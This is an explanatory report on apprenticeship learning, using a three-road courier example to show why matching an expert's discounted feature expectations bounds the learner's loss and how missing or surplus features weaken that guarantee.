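# When matching an expert's feature expectations guarantees near-expert performance

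## Learning from an expert when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by watching an expert perform it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions step by step and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good each step was. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and the program searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In apprenticeship learning, the designer has recordings of an expert instead of a specified reward, and wants behaviour about as good as the expert's by the expert's own, unknown standard.

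Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in a large class of cases a program can perform as well as an expert without knowing the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties such as speed or distance to the next car. A program that collects as much of each feature over time as the expert does then earns the same reward. If it collects nearly as much of each, it earns nearly the same reward, and it never has to find the weights.

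### Why designers do not simply write the reward

Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs a number for each of these. They could drive competently but did not believe they could set those numbers with any confidence. The goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a program needs it as a function of lanes, speeds and distances. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction for general readers, gives the example of a designer having to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

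In practice, engineers guess a reward, look at the resulting behaviour, and adjust the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might give +1 whenever the merging car brings its speed closer to that of the car beside it, and −1 whenever the difference grows. This reward covers speed but ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to tune it again. Even a much simpler task, inserting a peg from camera images, takes a non-trivial reward function, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

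A designer could also skip rewards and train a program to copy the expert's action in each situation. This method, called behaviour cloning, is simple and often effective, but small copying errors carry the program into situations for which it has no expert example. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone can learn to turn right at one particular intersection, but not what to do at an intersection that the expert's routes did not include. Abbeel and Ng made a similar objection to methods that make a robot retrace the expert's path, because the traffic on a highway is different every time.

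Matching features avoids this because the learner tries out its own behaviour and counts the features it collects. It needs access to the environment, or a good model of it, to do so.

### The model and the courier

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T that give the chance of each next state after each action, a distribution D over starting states, a discount factor γ, and a reward R. This report deals with an MDP without the reward, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R.

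The running example is a courier who makes the same delivery repeatedly and picks one of three roads at every step. The situation never changes, so the model has a single state and three actions, A, B and C. The designer of a delivery robot can watch an expert courier but does not know how the expert weighs a fast trip against a quiet one.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the expert's policy, πE, the expert chooses independently at each step, taking road A with probability 60%, road B with probability 40%, and never road C.

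The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. A reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, starting from t = 0. For the courier, γ = 0.9, so a trip 22 steps ahead counts for a little under a tenth of a trip now. If every step gives 1, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1−γ) = 10. This is the highest total possible for a feature that lies between 0 and 1, so every total in this example should be compared with 10.

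Features come next. A feature φ is a measured property of a state, or of a state and an action, and the usual scaling puts it between 0 and 1. With k features, φ is a vector of k numbers. Abbeel and Ng mostly write features of states alone, and remark that features of state and action add no difficulty. The courier needs that second form, since there is only one state and all the differences lie in the choice of road. The two features are speed and quiet:

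- road A is fast and noisy, φ(A) = (1, 0);
- road B is slow and quiet, φ(B) = (0, 1);
- road C is poor on both counts, φ(C) = (0.2, 0.2).

A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + … + w_kφ_k, with fixed weights. The symbol w\* denotes the true weights, which define the expert's own standard. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of these weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward of any single step between −1 and 1. The guarantee depends on this condition, because without some limit on the weights, a tiny difference in features could produce an arbitrarily large difference in reward.

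Recent papers still use this set-up. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) uses it with the same limit on the weights, and *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) describes the linear reward as common in imitation learning. The second paper, however, lets the weights change from one time step to the next. One total per feature then no longer determines a policy's reward, so the learner has to match the features at each step.

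### Why the value of a policy equals w·μ

The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the policy runs:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, and the sum is over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The result is a vector with one number per feature. For the expert courier, the average step has speed 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and quiet 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Multiplying by 10 gives μE = (6, 4).

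The value of a policy is its expected discounted total of reward. For a linear reward, three lines connect it to μ:

value(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

value(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

value(π) = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π ] = w·μ(π)

The top line is the definition, and the middle line substitutes the linear reward. The last line moves w outside the average, which works because w is the same at every step and in every run, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. So under any given linear reward, a policy's value depends only on its k feature expectations. Two policies with the same μ have the same value for every choice of weights, even if they behave very differently.

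Arora and Doshi also write a policy's value as a sum over states and actions, where each reward is multiplied by the expected number of times the policy visits that state and action, with later visits discounted. These discounted counts form the policy's occupancy measure. The expert courier's occupancy measure is 6 for road A, 4 for road B and 0 for road C. Feature expectations condense the occupancy measure into one number per feature. In a problem with millions of states and a dozen features, this reduces millions of numbers to a dozen.

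If the expert cares mostly about speed, with weights w = (0.7, 0.3), the expert's value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. If quiet matters more, with w = (0.2, 0.8), the value is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The same arithmetic gives the value of always taking one road.

| Policy | μ (speed, quiet) | Value if w = (0.7, 0.3) | Value if w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: A 60%, B 40% | (6, 4) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
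| Always A | (10, 0) | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Always B | (0, 10) | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Always C | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A designer who does not know the weights cannot tell from this table whether "always A" is better or much worse than the expert. A policy with μ = (6, 4) avoids this risk because it performs exactly as well as the expert in both columns and would do so under any other weights.

One more kind of policy belongs here. A mixed policy is a lottery that picks one policy at the start of a run and follows it throughout. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are

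μ(mixed) = λ μ(π₁) + (1 − λ) μ(π₂)

and the same holds for a lottery over any number of policies. A lottery that picks "always A" with probability 0.6 and "always B" with probability 0.4 has μ = 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10) = (6, 4), exactly the expert's. Mixing matters because a learner often finds several policies that miss the expert's feature expectations on different sides, and a lottery over them can land on the target.

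The lottery does not behave like the expert on any single run, though. With w = (0.7, 0.3), it earns either 7 or 3 on each run, averaging 5.4 over many runs. The expert, who chooses afresh at each step, mostly ends within half a point of 5.4. Value is an average, so matching feature expectations does not guarantee a similar spread. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* addresses the harder problem of reproducing the whole distribution of the expert's totals.

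### Why the expert's behaviour does not reveal the weights

An obvious plan is to infer the weights from the expert's behaviour and then optimise for them. Inferring them is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng had studied with Stuart Russell in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). That paper called the main obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Arora and Doshi note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it also leaves the best policy unchanged.

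The ambiguity goes well beyond such trivial cases. Suppose a different courier always takes road A. The weights (0.6, 0.4) explain this, since A then earns 0.6 per step, B 0.4 and C 0.2. The weights (0.5, −0.5), which describe a courier who dislikes quiet roads, explain it equally well, since A then earns 0.5, B −0.5 and C 0. Watching the courier cannot show which weights are correct while road A stays open. If A closes, a courier with the first weights should switch to B, and one with the second weights should switch to C.

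Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), crediting Russell in 1998, point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, so more data of the same kind does not help. They offer a solution for problems with entropy regularisation, where a policy earns a bonus for acting randomly. It requires demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, so watching one expert in one environment is not enough.

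Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. This is a sensible heuristic, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen reward is the true one. For example, if the 60/40 courier is choosing optimally, roads A and B must earn the same, so the weights must be equal, say (0.5, 0.5). "Always A" is then also optimal, and a learner that optimises these weights may well return it. That does no harm if the true weights are equal, because both policies are worth 5. But if the courier is a little careless and the true weights are (0.2, 0.8), "always A" earns 2.0 and the expert earns 4.4. A learner that matched (6, 4) would earn as much as the expert in either case.

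Abbeel and Ng therefore aim for near-expert performance without trying to recover the true reward weights. The candidate reward that their algorithm produces in each round need not correspond to what the expert wants, though readers can mistake it for the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post that compares the method with its author's own proposal, describes the candidate more accurately as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far.

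### The guarantee in words

If a policy's feature expectations are within a distance ε (the matching error) of the expert's, then the policy's value is within ε of the expert's value under every linear reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1. The next section gives the short proof. Whether the result is useful in a given application depends on three conditions.

The guarantee requires the reward to be linear in the features. Suppose a driver likes speed only when the road ahead is clear. No weighted sum of "speed" and "clear road" expresses that preference, so a learner could match the expert's totals for both features while driving fast in heavy traffic. A designer who notices the problem can often fix it by adding a feature for the combination.

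The features must also cover everything the true reward depends on. If the list for a driving program leaves out the distance to pedestrians, the program can match the expert on every listed feature and still pass much closer to people than the expert ever did. The guarantee would hold for all rewards built from the listed features, but the true reward would not be among them.

Finally, the expert has to be competent, though not necessarily optimal. Abbeel and Ng do not require optimality, and the 60/40 courier is not optimal under either set of weights in the table. But the guarantee only keeps the learner's value close to the expert's, so a learner that matches a poor expert also does poorly. If the expert had always taken road C, a perfect match would earn 2.0 in both columns, while the best road earns 7.0 in one and 8.0 in the other.

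## What the guarantee says and why it holds

Abbeel and Ng prove the guarantee in a few lines. Take a learner's policy π whose feature expectations μ lie within ε of the expert's μE, and any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Then:

|value(πE) − value(π)| = |w·μE − w·μ|

= |w·(μE − μ)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μE − μ‖₂

≤ 1 × ε = ε

The top line replaces each value with w·μ, which requires a linear reward with the same weights for both policies. The next line collects the terms, so the rest of the argument depends on the policies only through the difference between their feature expectations.

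The double bars denote norms, which measure the size of a vector. The 2-norm ‖x‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The 1-norm ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and the ∞-norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value. For the vector (0.3, −0.4), the 2-norm is 0.5, the 1-norm is 0.7 and the ∞-norm is 0.4. For every vector, ‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁.

The third line follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine is at most 1 in absolute value. The last line holds because the weights satisfy ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, so their Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ is also at most 1.

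Without that limit, the bound is ‖w\*‖₂ × ε, so if the true weights are five times as long, the possible loss is five times as large. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) quotes the bound in this form. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) explains that the scale can be fixed because rescaling a reward changes the size of any loss but not which policy is best.

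The proof does not depend on how the learner found its policy, whether the expert is optimal, or how rewards are discounted. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) note that their results carry over to tasks of fixed length and to average reward per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same proof step to very large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the crowd. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) states more generally that if every relevant average matches, the gap in value is zero whatever the reward.

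### The exact worst case is the largest single-feature gap

A learner might take road A about 62.7% of the time and road B about 35.7%, and waste the remaining 1.7% or so on road C. Its feature expectations are then (6.3, 3.6), against the expert's (6, 4). It has 0.3 more speed and 0.4 less quiet than the expert, so the Euclidean distance between their feature expectations is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of up to 0.5.

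No allowed reward produces a loss that large. Cauchy-Schwarz gives equality only when w points exactly along the gap. Here that would take the weights (−0.6, 0.8), whose absolute values sum to 1.4, well over the limit. A more careful calculation gives the true worst case. Write dᵢ for the gap on feature i:

|w·d| ≤ |w₁||d₁| + … + |w_k||d_k|

≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_k|) × (largest |dᵢ|)

≤ largest |dᵢ|

This bound is a case of Hölder's inequality, which *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses for the same pairing of norms. The bound is exact because some allowed reward attains it. Brown and Niekum point out that an adversary who wants the learner to do badly should put all the allowed weight on the feature with the largest gap.

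For this learner, the worst weights are (0, 1). The expert earns 4.0 and the learner 3.6, a loss of 0.4. With equal weights (0.5, 0.5), the expert earns 5.0 and the learner 4.95, a loss of 0.05, because the learner's extra speed offsets most of its shortfall in quiet.

With two features, the difference between 0.5 and 0.4 hardly matters, but the gap grows with the number of features. If a learner misses each of 15 features by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.1 × √15, or about 0.39, but the learner can lose at most 0.1. With k features, the Euclidean distance can be up to √k times the worst loss. A designer who can tolerate a loss of 0.1 can therefore check the features one at a time and accept any policy that misses none of them by more than 0.1.

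That shortcut depends on the 1-norm limit. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) shows how the set of allowed weights determines the distance to measure, and other papers choose other sets. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) lets each weight range independently between −1 and 1, so the worst-case weights can penalize every gap at once. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* requires nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so the learner can do worse than the expert only if it falls short on some feature.

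| Allowed weights | Largest possible loss | Learner at (6.3, 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | Largest gap on any one feature | 0.4 |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance | 0.5 |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | Sum of the gaps on all features | 0.7 |
| No negative weights, sum equal to 1 | Largest shortfall on any one feature | 0.4 |

Readers of a guarantee should check the limit on the weights before looking at ε. If a paper reports only the largest single-feature gap but lets each weight range between −1 and 1, that gap could understate the possible loss by a factor of k.

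Abbeel and Ng use two limits on the reward weights. Their theorems assume that the 1-norm of the true weights is at most 1, while their algorithm searches over all weights of Euclidean length at most 1. The guarantee still holds because the algorithm's set contains every reward that the theorems cover, but the algorithm must match the expert's feature expectations more closely than the theorems require.

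### One policy for all rewards

The guarantee is that one fixed policy performs within ε of the expert for all allowed weights. The designer can therefore choose the policy before learning the true weights, or without ever learning them. This is stronger than saying that for every reward, some policy in a given collection does nearly as well as the expert, since that policy could differ from one reward to another.

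A collection might contain just two policies, "always A" and "always B". "Always A" beats the expert when speed matters more, and "always B" does when quiet matters more. The collection contains a good policy for every w, but a designer who does not know w has to pick one, and the wrong pick can earn less than half the expert's reward.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns a set of policies, so it provides the weaker guarantee. A suitable lottery over the set provides the stronger one, just as the 60/40 lottery over "always A" and "always B" matched the expert courier's feature expectations.

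Such a lottery exists in general because of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Zahavy and colleagues apply to this problem. The task can be treated as a game in which the designer picks a lottery over policies, an adversary picks weights w from a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members), and the score is the learner's value minus the expert's. By the theorem, the best score the designer can secure is the same whether the designer or the adversary moves first. So if the collection contains a good reply to each w, some lottery over the collection is a good reply to all of them.

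### A difference in totals, averaged over runs

The bound limits the difference between the expert's value and the learner's, so it does not guarantee the learner any percentage of the expert's value. Suppose the courier likes quiet and dislikes speed, with weights (−0.38, 0.62). The expert's value is −2.28 + 2.48 = 0.20, and the value of the learner at (6.3, 3.6) is about −0.16. The loss of 0.36 is within the bound of 0.4, but the learner's value is negative while the expert's is positive. Neu and Szepesvári give an example in which the ratio of the learner's value to the expert's falls towards minus infinity as the features are rescaled. Someone who needs "at least 95% of the expert's performance" also needs a lower limit on the expert's value.

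How much a given ε matters depends on γ and on whether the totals have been rescaled. In the courier's problem, the largest possible total is 10, so a loss of 0.4 is 4% of it. With γ = 0.99 the largest total would be 100, and the same loss would be only 0.4%. Some authors multiply discounted totals by 1−γ to get an average per step. Abbeel and Ng do this in a plot of their grid-world experiment, where γ is 0.99, so a distance of 0.01 on that plot is a distance of 1 in discounted totals.

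The absolute value bars in the proof make the bound two-sided. A learner that matches the expert to within ε can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire remark that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert but also "almost as badly".

Both values are averages over everything that varies from run to run, including the starting state. Suppose half of the courier's runs start at a north depot and half at a south depot, with the same three roads at each and no way to cross between them. The expert takes road A 60% of the time and road B 40% from both depots. A learner always takes A from the north, but from the south it takes A 20% of the time and B 80%. Its feature expectations are (10, 0) from the north and (2, 8) from the south, which average to (6, 4) and match the expert's exactly.

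With weights (0.7, 0.3), the expert earns 5.4 from either depot. The learner earns 7.0 from the north and 3.8 from the south. Its average is still 5.4, as guaranteed, but customers served from the south get worse service than the expert gave. If the company then closes the north depot, the learner's average drops to 3.8, and the guarantee no longer applies because the distribution of starting states has changed. A designer who cares about each depot should match the features separately for each one.

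### No claim about the recovered weights

The proof does not refer to the weights that an algorithm produces along the way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that even matching the expert's feature expectations perfectly does not determine a unique set of weights.

The candidate weights can badly misrepresent the expert's preferences when the match is close. In the simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, each new candidate is the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's current ones. For a learner at (6.3, 3.6), that gives (−0.3, 0.4). These numbers mean only that the learner has slightly more speed and slightly less quiet than the courier, but someone who read them as the courier's preferences would conclude that the courier dislikes speed.

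Recovering the reward weights is a separate problem. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that it gets easier with fewer features. The paper's theorem for linear rewards requires the features to be linearly independent, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. A designer who wants to reuse the reward in a new environment needs such a result, because matching feature expectations doesn't help there.

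### When matching is necessary

Matching is enough for near-expert performance. Whether it is also necessary depends on which rewards are possible.

If the true weights could be any whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the only policies that never earn less than the expert are those that match its feature expectations exactly. Any other policy has less or more of at least one feature than the expert. If it has less, it earns less than the expert when the true weights are +1 on that feature and 0 on all others. If it has more, it earns less when the weight on that feature is −1 instead. In both cases, the shortfall is exactly the size of the gap in that feature.

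The same argument covers approximate matching. If a learner loses at most ε to the expert under every allowed reward, each of its feature expectations is within ε of the expert's, and the Euclidean distance between the two vectors is at most ε√k. The argument needs only 2k rewards, two for each feature, which give that feature a weight of 1 or −1 and all others a weight of 0. No learner can beat the expert under every allowed reward, because −w is allowed whenever w is, and any gain under w is a loss under −w.

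Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Abbeel and Ng with showing that matching is both necessary and sufficient for equal performance. The derivation in Abbeel and Ng's conference paper shows only that it is sufficient. For a single fixed reward, matching is not necessary. Under equal weights, for example, "always A" earns as much as the expert even though its feature expectations are far from the expert's. Matching becomes necessary only when the designer wants equal performance under every reward in a large set.

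A designer who can rule out enough rewards can find a policy that performs at least as well as the expert without closely matching the expert's feature expectations. Suppose the designer knows that neither weight is negative, that they sum to 1, and that the courier cares about speed at least as much as quiet. "Always A" then earns 10w₁ and the expert earns 6w₁ + 4w₂. The difference, 4(w₁ − w₂), is never negative, so "Always A" does at least as well as the expert under every remaining reward, although the Euclidean distance between their feature expectations is about 5.7.

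Sometimes a learner can beat the expert by knowing only whether each feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire build their method on this. Suppose a more careless expert uses road A half the time, B 30% and C 20%, with feature expectations (5.4, 3.4). A learner at (6, 4) has 0.6 more of both features, so it beats this expert by exactly 0.6 under any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Knowing the signs gives no such advantage over the original 60/40 expert, because that courier never takes road C and any gain in speed means losing at least as much quiet.

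If the designer is unsure whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, Syed and Schapire advise listing both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature restores the full set of rewards, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. The advantage over the expert came entirely from what the designer knew about the reward, so it is only as reliable as that knowledge.

A driving test by Brown and Niekum shows what can happen when the set of rewards is too large. In their one simulated demonstration, the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They compared three policies with this demonstration using six features, one for each of five lanes (two of them off-road) and one for collisions. For each policy they computed the worst-case loss, which is the largest gap on any single feature, and a second bound that gives more weight to rewards that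 would explain the demonstration.

| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case loss | Bound using likely rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The safe driver ranked last by the worst-case measure, behind the one that was trying to crash. The safe driver spent far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the worst-case reward could depend only on being in the right lane. A large gap shows only that some allowed reward, possibly an absurd one, would penalise the policy heavily, so it is not evidence that the policy is bad.

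The bound based on likely rewards ranked all three policies correctly, but it needs an assumption about how reliably the expert picks good actions. In a separate grid-world test, the expert acted at random 20% of the time. When Brown and Niekum set their method to assume the expert was more reliable than it was, the bounds were often below the true loss.

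## Checking that the reward is a weighted sum of the features

The guarantee requires that some fixed weights w, within the limit on their size, give R\*(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) for every state and action, where R\* is the true reward. Having a linear reward and choosing the right features are a single requirement, because whether a reward is linear depends on the features chosen. Changing the features can turn a nonlinear reward into a linear one.

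### Two ways to get the list wrong

Take again the driver who likes speed only on a clear road, and suppose that each fast step on a clear road earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The designer records two features, "fast" and "clear road", each of which is 0 or 1. At every step the road is clear with probability one half, whatever the driver does. The expert drives fast when the road is clear and slowly when it isn't, so half the expert's steps have features (1, 1) and half have (0, 0). A learner does the opposite, which puts half its steps at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

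| Policy | Fast | Clear road | Fast on a clear road | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learner | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The learner matches the expert exactly on both listed features but earns nothing, because the true reward is the product of the two. If the designer adds that product as a third feature, the reward becomes a weighted sum with weights (0, 0, 1), although the driver's preferences haven't changed. The learner now differs from the expert by 5 on the new feature. The reward must be linear in the features, but the designer can compute each feature in any way, for example as a product, a square or a yes-or-no threshold.

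The list can also omit a feature that the reward depends on. Suppose the courier's road A comes in two versions, one safe and one on which the courier bumps into a pedestrian. Both are equally fast and noisy, so both have the visible features (1, 0). The true weights are 0.25 on speed, 0.25 on quiet and −0.5 on collisions, but the designer left collisions off the list. The expert takes the safe version of A 60% of the time and road B 40% of the time, which earns 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. A learner that replaces the safe version of A with the colliding one has the same visible totals, (6, 4), but earns 2.5 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5.

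Both examples fail because two policies agree on every total the designer counts but differ on one the designer doesn't. That total is fast steps on a clear road for the driver and collisions for the courier.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes a medical case that combines both problems. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset does not include blood pressure. A learner that matches only the doctors' overall treatment rates could give A to a random quarter of patients. It would then choose correctly for 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of all patients.

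### What a misfit costs

Few real lists fit exactly, so the useful question is how much a small misfit can cost. Let the representation error η be the largest per-step difference between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. The true reward is then w·φ plus a leftover e, which never exceeds η in absolute value. The value of any policy splits the same way:

value(π) = w·μ(π) + E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

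The last term lies between −η/(1−γ) and η/(1−γ), because each step contributes at most η in either direction. Subtracting the learner's value from the expert's gives

|value(πE) − value(π)| ≤ |w·(μE − μ)| + 2η/(1−γ)

≤ ε + 2η/(1−γ)

The factor of 2 arises because, at every step, the leftover can add η to the expert's reward and subtract η from the learner's.

The courier's collisions can produce this worst case. A step on safe A is worth 0.25 and a step on colliding A is worth −0.25, but any weighted sum of speed and quiet gives them the same value. The best shared value is 0, which is off by 0.25 for each. A weight of 0.25 on quiet fits road B exactly and is off by only 0.05 on road C. The largest error is therefore η = 0.25, and the bound on the loss after a perfect match is 2 × 0.25 × 10 = 5. If the expert always takes safe A and the learner always takes colliding A, both have visible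 totals of (10, 0), but the expert earns 2.5 and the learner earns −2.5, a loss of exactly 5. Compared with the 60/40 expert, the learner loses only 3, because both spend 40% of their steps on road B, where the fit is exact.

Abbeel and Ng address this problem in two sentences, stating that the learner falls short of the expert by at most O(η), in the notation used here. The O omits a constant factor of 2/(1−γ), which is 20 for the courier and 200 for their grid-world experiment, where γ is 0.99. Syed and Schapire include the full term, 2η/(1−γ), in a longer error bound. Since the largest possible total reward is 1/(1−γ), a representation error of 0.01 per step can reduce the learner's total by up to 2% of that maximum for any γ. Collecting more demonstrations or training for longer does not reduce this loss.

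Designers can often tighten the bound by adding a feature that equals 1 at every step. When runs never end, every policy collects the same total of this feature, so the learner matches it automatically. For the driver who likes speed on a clear road, the best weights on the two original features are ⅓ each, which gives η = ⅓ and a bound of 6.7. With the constant feature added, the best weights are ½ for fast, ½ for clear road and −¼ for the constant. The error is then ¼ in all four situations, so the bound falls to 5, exactly the learner's loss. If a policy can end a run early, the constant feature measures how long runs last, and the learner has to match it like any other feature.

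The limit on the weights matters here too. Syed and Schapire define representation error using only weights within the limit, so a perfectly linear reward can have a representation error if its weights are too large. Take a courier with true weights (0.8, 0.8). The best weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 are (0.5, 0.5), which miss roads A and B by 0.3 each and give a bound of 6 even for a perfect match. It makes more sense to keep the true weights and multiply the matching error by 1.6, which gives a loss of zero for a perfect match. More generally, for any weights w:

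loss ≤ ‖w‖₁ × (largest single-feature gap) + 2 × (largest misfit using w)/(1−γ)

The bound holds for every choice of w, so the smallest value of the right-hand side applies.

### Looking for a misfit without knowing the reward

A designer who doesn't know R\* cannot compute η, but can find out that it is large by looking for two situations with identical features and asking the expert whether one is better. If the true rewards of the two situations differ by δ, then η is at least δ/2, because any weighted sum of the features gives both the same reward. The true rewards of safe and colliding A differ by 0.5, so η is at least 0.25.

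A similar question detects missing combinations. Under any weighted sum of "fast" and "clear road", going fast has to be worth the same in traffic as on a clear road:

R(1, 1) − R(0, 1) = R(1, 0) − R(0, 0)

If the two sides differ by δ, then η is at least δ/4, because four leftovers have to account for the difference. The designer can use this test without precise numbers by asking a driver whether the benefit of extra speed depends on the traffic. If the driver says yes, the designer adds the product.

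The search has to go beyond the demonstrations. In the collision example, the weights (0.25, 0.25) fit every step the expert took, because the expert never hits anyone. Even a regression on the expert's own scores for those steps would have fit perfectly. The misfit is in situations that the expert avoids but the learner can reach, so it helps to run the learner and ask the expert what is wrong with the results.

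Demonstrations can give one kind of clue that information is missing, when an expert acts differently in situations that look identical in the data. For the doctors above, a conventional method would rate treatment B as better and count a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. Benac and colleagues point out that a missing measurement explains the data equally well. Their method fits one reward to all the recorded runs, then holds it fixed and searches for the smallest adjustments to it in each run that make the expert's actions look close to optimal. If these adjustments are large, a lot of information may be missing.

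They tested the method on artificial navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. They report that the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information and that hiding unimportant features had little effect. The method cannot recover the missing information, and it assumes that the experts acted almost optimally. The 60/40 courier would raise the same suspicion. That courier might check the weather before every trip or pick roads at random, and the recorded choices alone may not show which.

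### Surplus features and the extreme case

The opposite mistake is to list features that the expert doesn't care about. Such features don't break the guarantee, because zero is an allowed weight. Suppose road A has a north and a south pavement, equally fast and noisy, and the designer lists "south side" as a third feature. If the expert always uses the north side and the learner always uses the south, the gap on that feature is 6, but the learner loses no reward.

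As in the collision example, the learner matches the expert on speed and quiet but differs by 6 on an extra feature. Only the weight on that feature differs between the two examples, and the designer doesn't know it. Leaving out collisions lowers the value by 3, while including the pavement doesn't lower it, so a designer who is unsure about a feature should generally include it.

Including it does have drawbacks. A gap of 6 out of a possible 10 makes the formal guarantee useless, so the designer has to make the learner copy a habit that doesn't matter. The learner also needs more demonstrations to estimate the additional totals. Abbeel and Ng observed this need for more demonstrations in a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. Each block had only a 10% chance of carrying any reward. Their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when it used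 only the features of the rewarding blocks than when it used all 64, though a real designer would not know which blocks to keep.

Coarse features of this kind can also create representation error. In that experiment, the reward was constant within each block, so the fit was exact. If it had varied, the best single value for a block would have been the midpoint between its highest and lowest rewards. With no limit on the weights, η would then have been half the largest gap between those two rewards in any block.

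Finer features reduce the spread. At the extreme, the designer gives every state-action pair its own feature. Any reward is then a weighted sum of the features, because each feature's weight is the reward for its pair. Abbeel and Ng mention that their method covers fully general rewards in this case. The feature expectations then become the occupancy measure.

This removes the representation error but makes the usual limit on the weights very restrictive. With four actions, the 128 by 128 grid has 65,536 state-action pairs, and the absolute values of their rewards would have to sum to at most 1. To cover every reward between −1 and 1, each weight has to vary independently, and the learner can then lose up to the sum of all the gaps. The earlier learner at (6.3, 3.6), which wastes a few steps on road C, has occupancy gaps of about 0.27, 0.43 and 0.17, so it can lose up to 0.87. With speed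 and quiet as the only features, it could lose at most 0.4.

The designer also loses the main benefit of using features. "Speed" means the same thing on every road, so a learner can match the expert's total speed while driving on roads the expert rarely used. With one feature per state-action pair, the learner has to take each action in each state as often as the expert does.

### Units and the size of the weights

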